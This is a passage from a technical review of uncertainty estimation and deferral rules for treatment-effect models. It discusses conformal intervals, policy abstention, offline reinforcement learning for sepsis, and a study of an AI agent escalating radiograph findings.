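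The table shows the CATE error among the remaining children for a pair of networks, one for each treatment option. The last row comes from a larger study of pregnant women and their children, in which both treatments and outcomes were simulated.

| Data | Share deferred | At random | By propensity score | By uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants, unmarried mothers withheld | 50% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
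| Infants, nobody further withheld | 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pregnancy study | 10% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Withholding recommendations based on uncertainty gave the lowest error for all six kinds of model that Jesson and colleagues tried, including BART. When unmarried mothers were left out of the training data, the errors ranged from 1.2 to 1.8, compared with 2.0 to 2.7 for propensity trimming.

There are two reasons to read the first row cautiously. First, a propensity score describes how doctors or researchers assign treatment, not whether a kind of patient is in the data, so there was little reason to expect it to identify the missing families. Distance from the training patients would have been a stronger baseline. Second, the thresholds came from the training data. If half of the test set is unfamiliar and uncertainty separates the two halves with an AUROC of 0.75, a threshold that defers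 half of the training patients would defer about two thirds of the test patients (assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread). That could exaggerate the advantage of uncertainty at a nominal deferral rate of 50 percent, but it can't explain all of it, because random deferral has about the same error at any rate and uncertainty did better across the whole range.

The second row is more relevant to never-treated groups. Hill, who prepared the data, had removed every treated child of a non-white mother to make the treated and untreated groups differ, so the children of non-white mothers are a never-treated group in the original data. The error fell from 0.9 to 0.7, but Jesson and colleagues report it for all the remaining children, so the result doesn't show whether the model withheld recommendations for this group or for other children who were hard to predict.

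Künzel and colleagues studied a never-treated group using data from an experiment on voter turnout instead of patient data. They assigned everyone aged 30 to 40 to the untreated group, then formed confidence intervals for the CATE by retraining their models on many random resamples of the data. They had hoped for very wide intervals in this age group and described the result as problematic. This is probably because a tree-based model fills the gap with predictions for treated people just under 30 and just over 40. Most resamples contain plenty of those people, so the predictions hardly change. In a related simulation with overlap, the intervals still contained the true effect less often than the stated 95 percent, and for one method the bias was about as large as the intervals. A deferral rule that used these intervals could make confident recommendations for a group with no treated members.

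*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tests a newer model on Jesson and colleagues' benchmark and reports that it outperformed all the alternatives. Like SNGP, the model combines a distance-preserving network with an approximate Gaussian process, but it uses a different approximation. SNGP's approximation has a fixed number of features, which makes its last layer a linear model whose weights the data eventually determine. In an example with a gap in the training data, SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was high with 1,000 training cases but almost as low as elsewhere with a million. A hospital using SNGP could therefore defer fewer never-treated patients as it accumulates records of other patients.

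### Training on flipped treatments

As described earlier, one of Jesson and colleagues' models also trains on records with the treatment flipped, a step they call negative sampling. The model has separate branches for treated and untreated patients, and each branch turns a patient's record into a probability distribution over hidden characteristics. An untreated 85-year-old's record goes through both branches. Training fits the recorded outcome as usual in the untreated branch, but in the treated branch it only penalizes the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the patient's distribution and the prior.

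Flipping applies to all patients, including those with many treated counterparts. Its effect depends on the number of flipped records per real one, which is (1 − e(x))/e(x) in the treated branch. This ratio is 1 for a digit with a propensity score of 0.5 and 8 for the nines, while a never-treated group has no real treated records to balance the flipped ones. Flipping therefore pulls the nines strongly towards the prior even though the data include 666 treated nines, so the method can bring back some of the weakness of propensity trimming.

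In an illustration with a single input, negative sampling raised the uncertainty where overlap was missing and sharpened the boundary of that region. On the digits, it made almost no difference. With half the cases deferred by uncertainty, the CATE error was 0.037 with negative sampling and 0.033 without it, well within the variation between runs.

### Uncertainty about the effect or about its direction

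Whether to treat a patient can be an easy decision even when the drug's effect is very uncertain. The table compares two rules on three invented patients. A negative CATE means that the drug lowers the risk of death. One rule defers when the standard deviation of the CATE is above 0.05. The other defers when the 95 percent interval includes zero, meaning the drug could help or harm.

| Patient | CATE | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Rule based on spread | Rule based on zero |
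|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.02 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.04 | Recommend | Defer |
| B | −0.40 | 0.10 | −0.60 to −0.20 | Defer | Recommend |
| The 85-year-old | −0.05 | 0.30 | −0.64 to 0.54 | Defer | Defer |

Patient B would lose a recommendation for a drug that almost certainly helps. Durso-Finley, Falet and colleagues (2023) warn about this problem in *Improving Image-Based Precision Medicine with Uncertainty-Aware Causal Models*. They predicted new brain lesions in 2,389 people with multiple sclerosis from four randomized trials. Errors fell as they dropped the most uncertain predictions, but they note that this could exclude the patients who respond most to a drug. They recommend considering the size of the response together with its uncertainty. However, they measured uncertainty as the variance of the predicted outcome, which is not a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and they did not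 hold out any group of patients.

The rule based on zero can recommend a useless drug for a never-treated group. In the earlier example of separate Bayesian models, a drug with no effect appeared to raise such a group's recovery score by 2, with a standard deviation of about 1. The 90 percent interval, from about 0.4 to 3.6, excludes zero, so the rule would recommend the drug. A rule based on spread would probably defer.

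Gutman and colleagues address this with a rule that defers if the patient's estimated propensity score is outside a chosen range or if the interval for the CATE includes zero. The propensity condition would make the rule defer for the never-treated group in the example, even though that group's interval excludes zero.

They applied the rule to patients admitted with heart failure who then developed a kidney injury. Doctors must choose between reducing the diuretic dose, which may spare the kidneys, and keeping or raising it, which helps the heart. Of 530 hospital stays in the test set, 461 had propensity scores in the accepted range of 0.21 to 0.9. The rule deferred another 139 because of its condition on the CATE, leaving roughly 60 percent of the stays with a recommendation. The interval for this second condition allowed for a small amount of hidden confounding but used only a point estimate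 for statistical uncertainty, so these 139 deferrals are not evidence about epistemic uncertainty.

Gutman and colleagues estimate the effect of such a policy by assuming that deferred patients get the treatment their doctors actually gave them. With deferral by propensity score alone, the two best policies would reverse an estimated 41 to 46 percent of the rise in creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function), compared with 22 percent under actual care. Reducing the dose for everyone would reverse about 38 percent and, given the data, may be just as good as those two policies.

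Gutman and colleagues also argue that patients with extreme propensity scores usually don't need a recommendation, because clinicians already treat them consistently. But consistent treatment can be wrong, as when doctors widely withheld alteplase from stroke patients over 80, who turned out to benefit from it. Deferring to clinicians leaves such a practice in place, and the hospital gains no data that could correct it.

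The rule in *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2026) withholds treatment by default and recommends it only when a low quantile of the estimated benefit is above zero. For the 85-year-old, withholding the drug has the same result as deferring to doctors who never prescribe it. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) lists other responses to high uncertainty, such as collecting more information or restricting the available options, and argues that the choice should depend on how reversible the action is. For a never-treated group, collecting information could mean running a trial.

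### Conformal intervals as the propensity score nears zero

Conformal prediction gives intervals a coverage guarantee that doesn't depend on a good model or prior. In *Synthetic Counterfactual Labels for Efficient Conformal Counterfactual Inference*, Farzaneh, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) describe how Lei and Candès adapted it to potential outcomes. To predict an untreated patient's outcome with treatment, the method first trains a model to predict a lower and an upper limit for the treated outcome. It then takes a separate set of treated patients, the calibration set, and scores each by how far their outcome fell outside its limits, with a negative score if it fell inside. Finally, it widens the new patient's limits by an amount η, large enough to bring the required share of calibration outcomes inside their own limits.

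Treated patients are not representative of all patients, so each one gets a weight wᵢ = 1/e(xᵢ). The new patient gets a weight too, but the method has to allow for the possibility that their unknown outcome is far outside the limits. For 90 percent coverage, η must satisfy

(total weight of calibration patients with scores up to η) / (total weight of all calibration patients + 1/e(x)) ≥ 0.9.

Suppose the calibration set has 500 treated patients, each with a propensity score of 0.5. Their total weight is 1,000.

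| New patient's propensity score | Weight | Share of calibration outcomes that must be inside | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 90.2% | Finite |
| 0.05 | 20 | 91.8% | Finite |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99.0% | Finite but wide |
| 0.005 | 200 | 108% | Infinite |
| 0 | Undefined | None is enough | Infinite |

Below a propensity score of about 0.009, the 500 calibration patients together don't have enough weight, so the interval has to cover every possible outcome. That is a sensible result for a never-treated group, but it depends entirely on the propensity score, which *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) notes is usually unknown in observational data. If a hospital's propensity model gives the 85-year-old a score of 0.01 instead of 0, the interval becomes finite, and the outcomes of younger patients determine its width. Such mistakes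 are plausible because neural networks with similar accuracy can give widely different treatment probabilities when clinical data are limited (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024, *Clinical decision making under uncertainty*). Propensity trimming is vulnerable to the same mistakes.

The guarantee is also an average over all patients. If a tenth of the patients are over 80, the intervals can have 90 percent coverage while containing every younger patient's outcome and none of the over-80s' outcomes. The intervals also include ordinary variation between patients, because each one describes a single patient's outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, a 90 percent prediction set must include both possibilities whenever the risk is between 10 and 90 percent, however much data the hospital has.

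Researchers have tried to make these intervals narrower or more stable. Farzaneh and colleagues add simulated treated outcomes for untreated patients to the calibration set and use real treated patients to correct the resulting bias. This narrowed the intervals in their tests, including one on the infant-health data. But the over-80s include no real treated patients to correct the bias with, and the method still assumes overlap. *Uncertainty Quantification for Topological Treatment Effects* (2026) instead weights patients by e(x)(1 − e(x)), which keeps the conformal weights bounded, though the intervals can still be infinite in small samples. This scheme gives a never-treated group zero weight, so the guarantee no longer covers it.

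*Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) proves that if a method's intervals for the individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0), keep their coverage for every distribution in a broad class, they must have infinite expected length, even when there is no hidden confounding and overlap holds. Useful intervals therefore need further assumptions about how outcomes behave, much as a Bayesian model needs a prior.

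### Worst-case bounds

Susmann and colleagues' bounds could be used to decide when to withhold a recommendation, without a prior for the missing outcomes. For a never-treated group, the bounds always include zero, as they did for the hospital's over-80s. A rule that withholds a recommendation whenever the bounds include zero would therefore do so for every such group, whatever the model extrapolates.

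The bounds can still show whether the average effect across the whole population is positive or negative. At the hospital, the upper bound would fall below zero if the drug lowered the risk among younger patients by more than about 0.078, rather than the 0.05 assumed earlier.

The analyst must choose how low a propensity score has to be to count as missing overlap. Susmann and colleagues make this threshold adjustable. Raising it moves more patients into the worst-case part and widens the bounds, but it also removes patients whose effects are hard to estimate, so the final confidence interval can become narrower. The threshold determines individual recommendations because patients below it are always deferred. For these patients, the bounds are equivalent to propensity trimming, and errors in the propensity score directly affect the decision to defer.

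### Policies that learn when to abstain

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares treatment policies directly instead of estimating the CATE. It starts with a set of simple policies, such as all decision trees with three levels. The algorithm uses half the data to find the policy with the best estimated outcomes and every other policy that does nearly as well. For each of these, it creates a version that abstains on patients for whom that policy and the best one disagree. It then uses the other half to choose among these versions. An abstention scores the average of the patient's two potential outcomes plus a small bonus p.

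This resembles an ensemble, since disagreement between plausible candidates triggers the deferral. Sawarni and colleagues prove that with n patients, the loss compared with the best policy in the set is at most about

constant / (p · n · κ²),

up to logarithmic terms, where κ is the smallest propensity score, or distance from 1, that any patient may have. Reducing κ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes this bound 100 times larger. With a never-treated group κ is 0, and the guarantee disappears.

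The algorithm might not abstain for such a group. One version estimates a policy's value by weighting recorded outcomes, with survival coded as 1. In the data, 70 percent of untreated patients over 80 survive, so not treating them contributes 0.70 per patient to a policy's estimated value. Treating them contributes 0, because the data contain no treated patients over 80. Abstaining contributes half of 0.70 plus the bonus, or 0.35 + p. Unless the bonus is larger than 0.35, the algorithm will recommend against the drug for everyone over 80, however well it works. A second version fills in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, so its recommendation depends on a single extrapolation.

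*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) lets a policy return several treatments when the data don't show which is best, and leaves the choice to a clinician. One of its methods compares confidence bounds on the expected outcome of each treatment. This method would defer the decision for the 85-year-old only if the bounds on the treated outcome are wide, so the choice of outcome model matters as much here as it does for the variance of the CATE.

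### Confident recommendations from confounded data

None of these rules protects against hidden confounding if the interval accounts only for uncertainty from limited data. In the earlier example, doctors prefer to give a useless drug to sturdy patients but don't record sturdiness. Suppose half the patients are sturdy, with a 10 percent risk of death, and half are frail, with a 30 percent risk. Doctors treat 80 percent of the sturdy patients and 20 percent of the frail ones.

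The treated patients then have a death risk of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14, and the untreated patients have a risk of 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.26, so the drug appears to prevent 12 deaths per hundred patients.

| Patients in each treatment group | Estimated effect | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.12 | 0.056 | −0.23 to −0.01 |
| 1,000 | −0.12 | 0.018 | −0.15 to −0.09 |
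| 10,000 | −0.12 | 0.006 | −0.13 to −0.11 |

The estimated propensity score is 0.5 for everyone, so trimming removes nobody. The interval excludes the true effect of zero at every sample size, and more records only make the wrong recommendation look safer. The plausible models agree on the wrong answer because they all assume no hidden confounding.

Susmann and colleagues note that worst-case bounds under unrestricted hidden confounding always include zero, so a rule based on them would defer every patient. A hospital therefore has to assume some limit on the confounding, as Gutman and colleagues did, and justify it with clinical knowledge.

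### Numbers or a flag

Even a good uncertainty estimate is useful only if whoever receives it can act on it. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues tested this with chest radiographs in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026). They trained a network on 137,593 images to detect eight findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and estimated its epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Using the network's confidence alone to detect its errors gave an AUROC of 0.74, and adding the uncertainty raised this to 0.77.

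An AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then received the results for 500 new cases. For each finding, it could accept the network's answer or escalate, for example by asking a radiologist for a second reading. Hauke and colleagues gave the agent either the prediction alone or the prediction with its uncertainty, and presented this either as raw numbers or as a binary flag marking each finding as "elevated risk" or "normal". A small regression model, fitted to the network's errors on other images, produced the flag.

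With raw predictions and uncertainties, the agent caught 63 percent of the network's errors, no better than it could have done by making the best use of the predictions alone. With the same information as a flag, it caught 79 percent. The difference was largest for findings with above-median uncertainty:

| Findings with above-median uncertainty | Raw numbers | Binary flag |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 66% | 84% |
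| Wrong answer accepted | 8.5% | 2.7% |

Accepted errors fell from 8.5 to 2.7 percent partly because the agent escalated more often. It accepted 34 percent of these findings with raw numbers and 16 percent with the flag. Escalating the extra findings at random would have reduced accepted errors to about 4.0 percent, so the flag also helped the agent choose which findings to escalate.

Hauke and colleagues conclude that the specialist model should do the numerical reasoning and pass on a clear decision. The evidence comes from one hospital's images and one language model, and newer models may handle raw numbers better. No clinicians took part, so the result doesn't show how a doctor would respond to either format. The experiment also tested diagnosis rather than treatment, and it included only ordinary patients, not unfamiliar ones or those from groups never given a treatment in the training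 data.

Such a flag would be harder to build for a group that was never treated. Hauke and colleagues could set their flag by checking the network's answers against radiologists' labels, but the hospital with the age rule has no outcomes for treated patients over 80 to check against.

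## Treatments given repeatedly over time

The hospital with the age rule decides once per patient whether to give the drug. In intensive care, doctors decide every few hours whether to start a drug, change its dose or stop it, so a question about treatment is often about a whole sequence of decisions. The records can contain many examples of each decision but none of the full sequence.

### How gaps multiply

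Suppose doctors give a drug in each four-hour window with probability 0.2, independently of the other windows. The probability that a patient gets it in six windows in a row, which is a full day, is

0.2⁶ = 0.000064,

or about one stay in 15,625. A database of 21,189 stays would contain 1.4 such patients on average, and it would have a 26 percent chance of containing none.

A patient who is on a drug usually stays on it for a while, so real treatment decisions are not independent from one window to the next. In the last column below, a patient on the drug continues with probability 0.9 and a patient off it starts with probability 0.025, which keeps the share treated in any one window at 20 percent.

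| Plan for six windows | Independent decisions | Persistent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Drug in every window | 1 in 15,625 | 1 in 8 |
| Drug in the first, third and fifth windows only | 1 in 244 | 1 in 8 million |
| No drug | 1 in 4 | 7 in 10 |

Because treatment tends to persist from one window to the next, long courses are common, but the records contain almost no examples of plans that start and stop the drug. An overlap check that ignored each patient's earlier treatment would miss this, since it would find 20 percent of patients treated in each window.

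For a sequence of treatments, overlap therefore has to hold at every step, given everything recorded up to that point. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a protocol that always starts dialysis when creatinine exceeds 3.0. A plan without dialysis has no support in the data for any patient whose creatinine later rises above that level, even if it is normal today. The hospital can't list these patients in advance, as it can its over-80s, without predicting how they will respond to the earlier steps of the plan.

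Propensity methods also multiply probabilities across windows. One standard method weights each patient by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they got in each window, multiplied over all the windows. If patients have a 20% chance of getting the drug in each window, independently, a patient who got it in all six has a weight of 5⁶, or 15,625, and a patient who never got it has a weight of 1.25⁶, or about 3.8. One always-treated patient then counts as much as 4,096 never-treated patients, so an estimate for the full-day course could depend on one or two people.

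Many models avoid the problem by assuming that a patient's current state contains everything relevant about their history. They then need records of each treatment in each state, rather than each sequence of treatments. With 25 possible treatments per window, there are about 244 million possible treatment plans for a day, but a model with 752 states has only 18,800 pairs of state and treatment. However, the assumption may be wrong, and some of these pairs may still have no records.

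### Learning a treatment policy from sepsis records

Offline reinforcement learning uses only past records to learn a policy, a rule that chooses a treatment for each patient state. It estimates the value of each treatment in each state, meaning the expected long-term outcome if the patient gets that treatment now and the policy chooses all later ones.

Researchers often test these methods on sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and have to adjust both repeatedly. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) uses sepsis records from MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour windows, with 752 states and 25 dose combinations. Its neural network predicts the distribution of outcomes as a set of quantiles.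 Epistemic uncertainty is measured by how much each quantile varies across plausible networks, averaged over the quantiles.

Festor and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty was mostly low in the states that patients visited most often, and that high values appeared only in less visited states. This is the desired pattern, but it concerns unfamiliar patients in general, not patients who never received a particular treatment. Uncertainty was plotted by state, not by state and treatment, so a common state in which nobody ever got a high dose of vasopressors would count as well visited. Festor and colleagues also say in one place that the visit counts come from the records and in another that they come from simulations of the learned policy.

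A later test casts doubt on the method. In *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, Valdettaro and Faisal (2024) adapted it to a small grid world, an artificial problem in which an agent moves between squares towards a goal. Faisal also co-wrote the earlier study. By the end of training, epistemic uncertainty was low in every visited state, whatever the size of the data set, even with 25 recorded moves, fewer than the 80 the grid allows. The uncertainty fell with the training error as training went on.

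This may explain an encouraging result in the first study. Festor and colleagues tested their method on a grid of their own, letting only 1 percent of the moves from the central square into the training data, and the method correctly gave that square high uncertainty. But the network also trained on that square far less often, so the high uncertainty could reflect unfinished training. If so, a hospital that trained its network for longer might lose the warning even though it had no data from additional patients.

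### Treatments with no records

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) marked untried treatments directly in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*. They used 21,189 stays from the same database, with 200 states and 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. For each patient and time window, their display labels every treatment as acceptable, worse than the recommended treatment, or unobserved.

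The third group includes real patient groups that never received the treatment. Doctors seldom give vasopressors to patients who do not currently meet the criteria for sepsis, and Liu and colleagues note that the model can't evaluate or recommend vasopressors in states where no patient received them. They flag these states by counting records, which requires no estimate of uncertainty.

The reliability of counting depends on how well the states group similar patients. The clustering method puts every patient in the nearest state, including patients who resemble no one else in it. If the hospital with the age rule used such states and age had little influence on the clustering, people over 80 would share states with treated younger patients, and the drug would count as observed for the older patients too.

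Liu and colleagues relearned the treatment values from each of 100 bootstrap samples of patients to separate acceptable treatments from worse ones. By this method, 69.9 percent of the doctors' choices were worse than the recommended treatment with 99 percent confidence.

We think that figure overstates the evidence. The comparison uses a rank-sum test that appears to treat the resamples as independent data, which is the same error as pooling several training runs into one test. If two treatments' values differ by 0.06 and each has a standard error of 0.10, the difference is far from reliable, but with 100 resamples the test would still give a p-value of about 0.00003.

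The bootstrap has a more basic problem with treatments that nobody got. If the original records contain no example of a treatment in some state, no resample will contain one either, so the estimated value never moves from its starting value. If all values start at 0, all 100 resamples give 0 and the standard deviation is 0. This study counts discharge as 1 and death as −1, so a value of 0 would mean even odds of survival, with no visible uncertainty. A developer could start each resample from a different random value, but the spread would then depend on the starting values the developer chose.

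A treatment with one record can even look less certain than a treatment with none. A bootstrap resample includes any given patient about 63 percent of the time. If the only patient who got the treatment went home, the treatment's estimated value is 1 in the resamples that include that patient and stays at the default of 0 in the rest. The standard deviation across resamples is then 0.48, compared with 0 for a treatment with no records.

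The next table compares the bootstrap with a Bayesian estimate of the chance of survival that uses a uniform prior. The comparison assumes that the software fills in the same default whenever there are no records, and that each resample has as many records as the original data.

| Records of the treatment in this state | Standard deviation, bootstrap | Standard deviation, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
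| None | 0 | 0.29 |
| 5, all died | 0 | 0.12 |
| 5, of whom 3 survived | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 100, of whom 70 survived | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two methods agree when there are 100 records. When there are none, all of the Bayesian method's uncertainty comes from the prior. The second row is also a concern, because the bootstrap shows no spread when all five patients died, even though five patients are too few to establish that a treatment always fails. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bootstrap can't detect coincidental associations in the original sample.

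### What happens when a prior fills the gap

Valdettaro and Faisal put a prior on the probability of moving from one state to another under each treatment, which works like adding imaginary patients to the counts. They first added the same number for every possible next state, choosing 0.072 because it best fitted the sepsis records.

With 752 possible next states, that adds up to about 54 imaginary patients for every pair of state and treatment. If five real patients got a treatment in some state and all died, the model gives the next such patient only a 9 percent chance of dying in the next step (5.072 out of 59.1). A treatment that has failed every time can therefore look better than one with many records and a few successes. Valdettaro and Faisal found a state where this happened.

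Their solution was a more pessimistic prior. For each pair of state and treatment, it allows only next states that appear in the records, plus death. The five deaths then count fully, and the policy gains nothing by choosing a poorly tested treatment. Under the pessimistic model, the new policy's estimated survival was on average about 2.1 percent higher than that of the original method, which treated the observed frequencies as exact.

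However, this prior would be a poor way to warn doctors about missing data. If nobody in a given state got a treatment, the prior allows only death as the next state, so the model predicts certain death with a standard deviation of 0. The policy would avoid the treatment, but a doctor would see a confident prediction of harm instead of a sign that data are missing. The problem did not arise in the sepsis experiment because Valdettaro and Faisal removed every treatment with fewer than five records in a given state. This also means their results contain no evidence about treatments that a group never got.

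### Delphic uncertainty

Liu and colleagues found another source of error in states that mixed very sick patients with healthier ones. The healthier patients had received less treatment and survived more often, so the model learned to recommend too little treatment for everyone. They reduced the problem by building the states from combinations of measurements that correlated strongly with treatment and outcome. This can't help when doctors acted on information missing from the records.

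Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, proposed measuring the uncertainty caused by hidden confounding separately. They define a compatible world as a full account of the hidden factor and its influence on treatment and outcomes that reproduces the recorded data. Several worlds can fit the data equally well but imply different treatment effects. Delphic uncertainty is the variance of the estimated value across these worlds.

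The earlier example of a useless drug that doctors prefer to give to sturdy patients has at least two compatible worlds:

| | No hidden factor | Hidden sturdiness |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among treated patients in the records | 14% | 14% |
| Deaths among untreated patients in the records | 26% | 26% |
| Effect of the drug on the risk of death | −0.12 | 0 |

If the two worlds are equally plausible, the average effect is −0.06 and the standard deviation across worlds is 0.06. With 10,000 patients in each treatment group, the standard deviation from limited data was 0.006. The interval previously excluded zero at every sample size. It would now run from about −0.18 to 0.06, so a rule that defers when the interval includes zero would defer.

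Pace and colleagues split the total variance of a value into three parts:

total variance = average over worlds of (aleatoric + epistemic) + variance across worlds.

Delphic uncertainty does not shrink as more records of the same kind come in. To estimate it, the method trains several neural networks with different priors and architectures, each of which infers a hidden factor from a patient's record. The disagreement between the networks is used as the estimate. A policy-learning algorithm then subtracts a multiple of this estimate from each treatment's value.

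They tested the method on a simulation of sepsis care in which the simulated doctors knew whether a patient had diabetes but the records did not show it. The three estimates mostly behaved as intended. Of the three, epistemic uncertainty fell most with more data, aleatoric uncertainty rose most with noisier outcomes, and delphic uncertainty rose most with stronger confounding. Delphic uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment in the simulation whose effects depended on the hidden diabetes.

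The strength of confounding here is Γ, the ratio of the probabilities of treatment for patients who look identical in the records but differ in the hidden factor. In the sturdiness example, doctors treat 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other, so Γ is 4. As Γ increased in the simulation, policies learned with the delphic penalty did better than those from three standard methods.

Pace and colleagues also used real records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays. They removed up to 14 variables, such as age and diagnosis, from the records and could then use those variables to score the policies.

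| Variables removed | Γ | Standard offline method | With delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Age | 48 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

The penalty does little harm when nothing is hidden and helps when a lot is. However, these scores were estimated from past records, and nobody treated a patient according to the policies.

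Delphic uncertainty depends on which worlds the developer includes. If every network is built on the assumption that the hidden factor has only a weak influence, they will all give similar wrong answers, as ensemble members do when they extrapolate in the same way.

Pace and colleagues class both hidden confounding and missing combinations of state and treatment as structural biases that do not depend on the amount of data. In principle, worlds compatible with the data can differ in how a treatment affects a group that never got it, since no record rules any of them out. But the paper's method estimates a new policy's value by dividing by the probability that doctors gave the treatment. That probability is close to zero for such a group, so the estimates could vary wildly for numerical reasons. The paper's experiments concern hidden confounding, and none withheld a treatment from a group.

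### Predicting a patient's course under a plan

Trajectory models predict how a patient's condition will develop under a given treatment plan, without necessarily choosing the plan. They must account for feedback between treatment and condition. Feng and colleagues give the example of fluids that raise a patient's blood pressure, which then influences whether the doctor starts a vasopressor. Because blood pressure is both a result of the first treatment and a reason for the second, ordinary regression can't adjust for it correctly.

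One solution is g-computation. The analyst fits a model of how the patient's measurements change from one step to the next, then simulates the patient forward with the treatments fixed by the plan. Repeating the simulation with different plausible models gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but the estimate depends on whether each simulation keeps the same model throughout. Suppose the models' estimates of a drug's effect on the risk of death in each window have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the effects of six windows add up. If each simulation uses one model from start to finish, the standard deviation of the total effect is 6 × 0.02, or 0.12. If the software draws a new model for every window, the errors partly cancel and the standard deviation is only √6 × 0.02, or about 0.05.

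Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Conditional Treatment Effect Estimation under Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, added dropout and ensembles to neural networks for g-computation. They tested these methods on two simulated data sets and one of real sepsis patients, under alternative rules for adjusting treatment over time. Accounting for model uncertainty improved calibration and decisions, especially in reducing the risk of the worst outcomes. Most of the intensive-care studies reported worse results for dropout and ensembles. However, these results are only indirect evidence about never-treated groups, because a new treatment rule may only combine familiar decisions in a new order, while a never-treated group has no data on the treatment decision itself.

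Dropout did worse in *Bayesian Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Hess, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2023). The paper's network updates its description of the patient in continuous time, so it can handle measurements taken at irregular intervals. The network's weights also follow random paths over time, and training fits the distribution of those paths to the data. Each prediction draws new paths, and the spread between predictions measures epistemic uncertainty.

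The Bayesian network was compared with a similar network that used Monte Carlo dropout, on data from a standard simulator of lung tumours. The training data had 10,000 simulated patients. Half the patients got chemotherapy for five weeks followed by radiotherapy for five weeks, and the rest got both treatments together for ten weeks. The Bayesian network's 95 to 99 percent intervals almost always contained the outcome at least as often as they should. The dropout network's intervals often contained it less often than they should, even though they were typically wider. Dropout must therefore have made the intervals too narrow for some patients and wider than necessary for many others.

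Hess and colleagues then withheld the predictions with the highest epistemic uncertainty, as in the deferral tests by Jesson and colleagues. For the Bayesian network, this lowered the treatment effect error in the remaining predictions. For the dropout network, the result was close to that of withholding predictions at random.

This is good evidence that the Bayesian network's uncertainty follows its errors when overlap is good, because the simulation assigned patients to the two schedules at random. Hess and colleagues expect uncertainty to rise for treatment sequences unlike those in the training data, but this experiment does not test that. They also report that increasing the setting for how much the weights fluctuate makes the intervals noticeably more conservative. As with the prior variance of a Gaussian process, the modeller would have to choose this setting without data from the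 never-treated group.

Schwarz, Casolo and Kilbertus (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Treatment Selection for Clinical Time Series*, used uncertainty to choose doses. Their method looks for the plan that minimizes

(distance from the desired outcome)² + λ · variance of the prediction,

where λ sets how heavily to penalize uncertainty. They tried it with five trajectory models, including the one by Hess and colleagues, on simulated patients with COVID-19 or low blood pressure. Errors generally fell as λ increased. In the blood-pressure simulation, however, some models got worse again at high values, because the method was choosing plans for their certainty and giving up on the desired outcome.

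For a never-treated group, a large enough λ always results in a recommendation to withhold the drug, even if it would help, because the treated outcome is the uncertain one. The doctor also can't tell from the plan whether it leaves out the drug because the drug works badly or because nobody in the group has tried it. Showing the variance separately would help the doctor distinguish the two.

Researchers could use the simulators in these studies to test the warning directly. They could generate training data in which patients with large tumours never get radiotherapy, then check whether uncertainty about radiotherapy rises for those patients. The simulators could also supply those patients' true outcomes with radiotherapy.

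Conformal methods have also begun to cover sequences of treatments. Longitudinal records break the methods' usual assumption that patients are interchangeable. To address this, *Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects in a Multiple Decision Point Framework* (2025) compares ways of weighting the calibration patients and finds that robust weights can bring coverage closer to the stated level.

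Weighting can't replace missing treatment sequences, though. With the weighting method described earlier, a 90 percent interval for a patient on the full-day course would be finite only if at least nine calibration patients had followed the same course, assuming they all had the same weight. If doctors made each decision in that course independently with probability 0.2, the hospital would need about 140,000 calibration stays to expect nine such patients.
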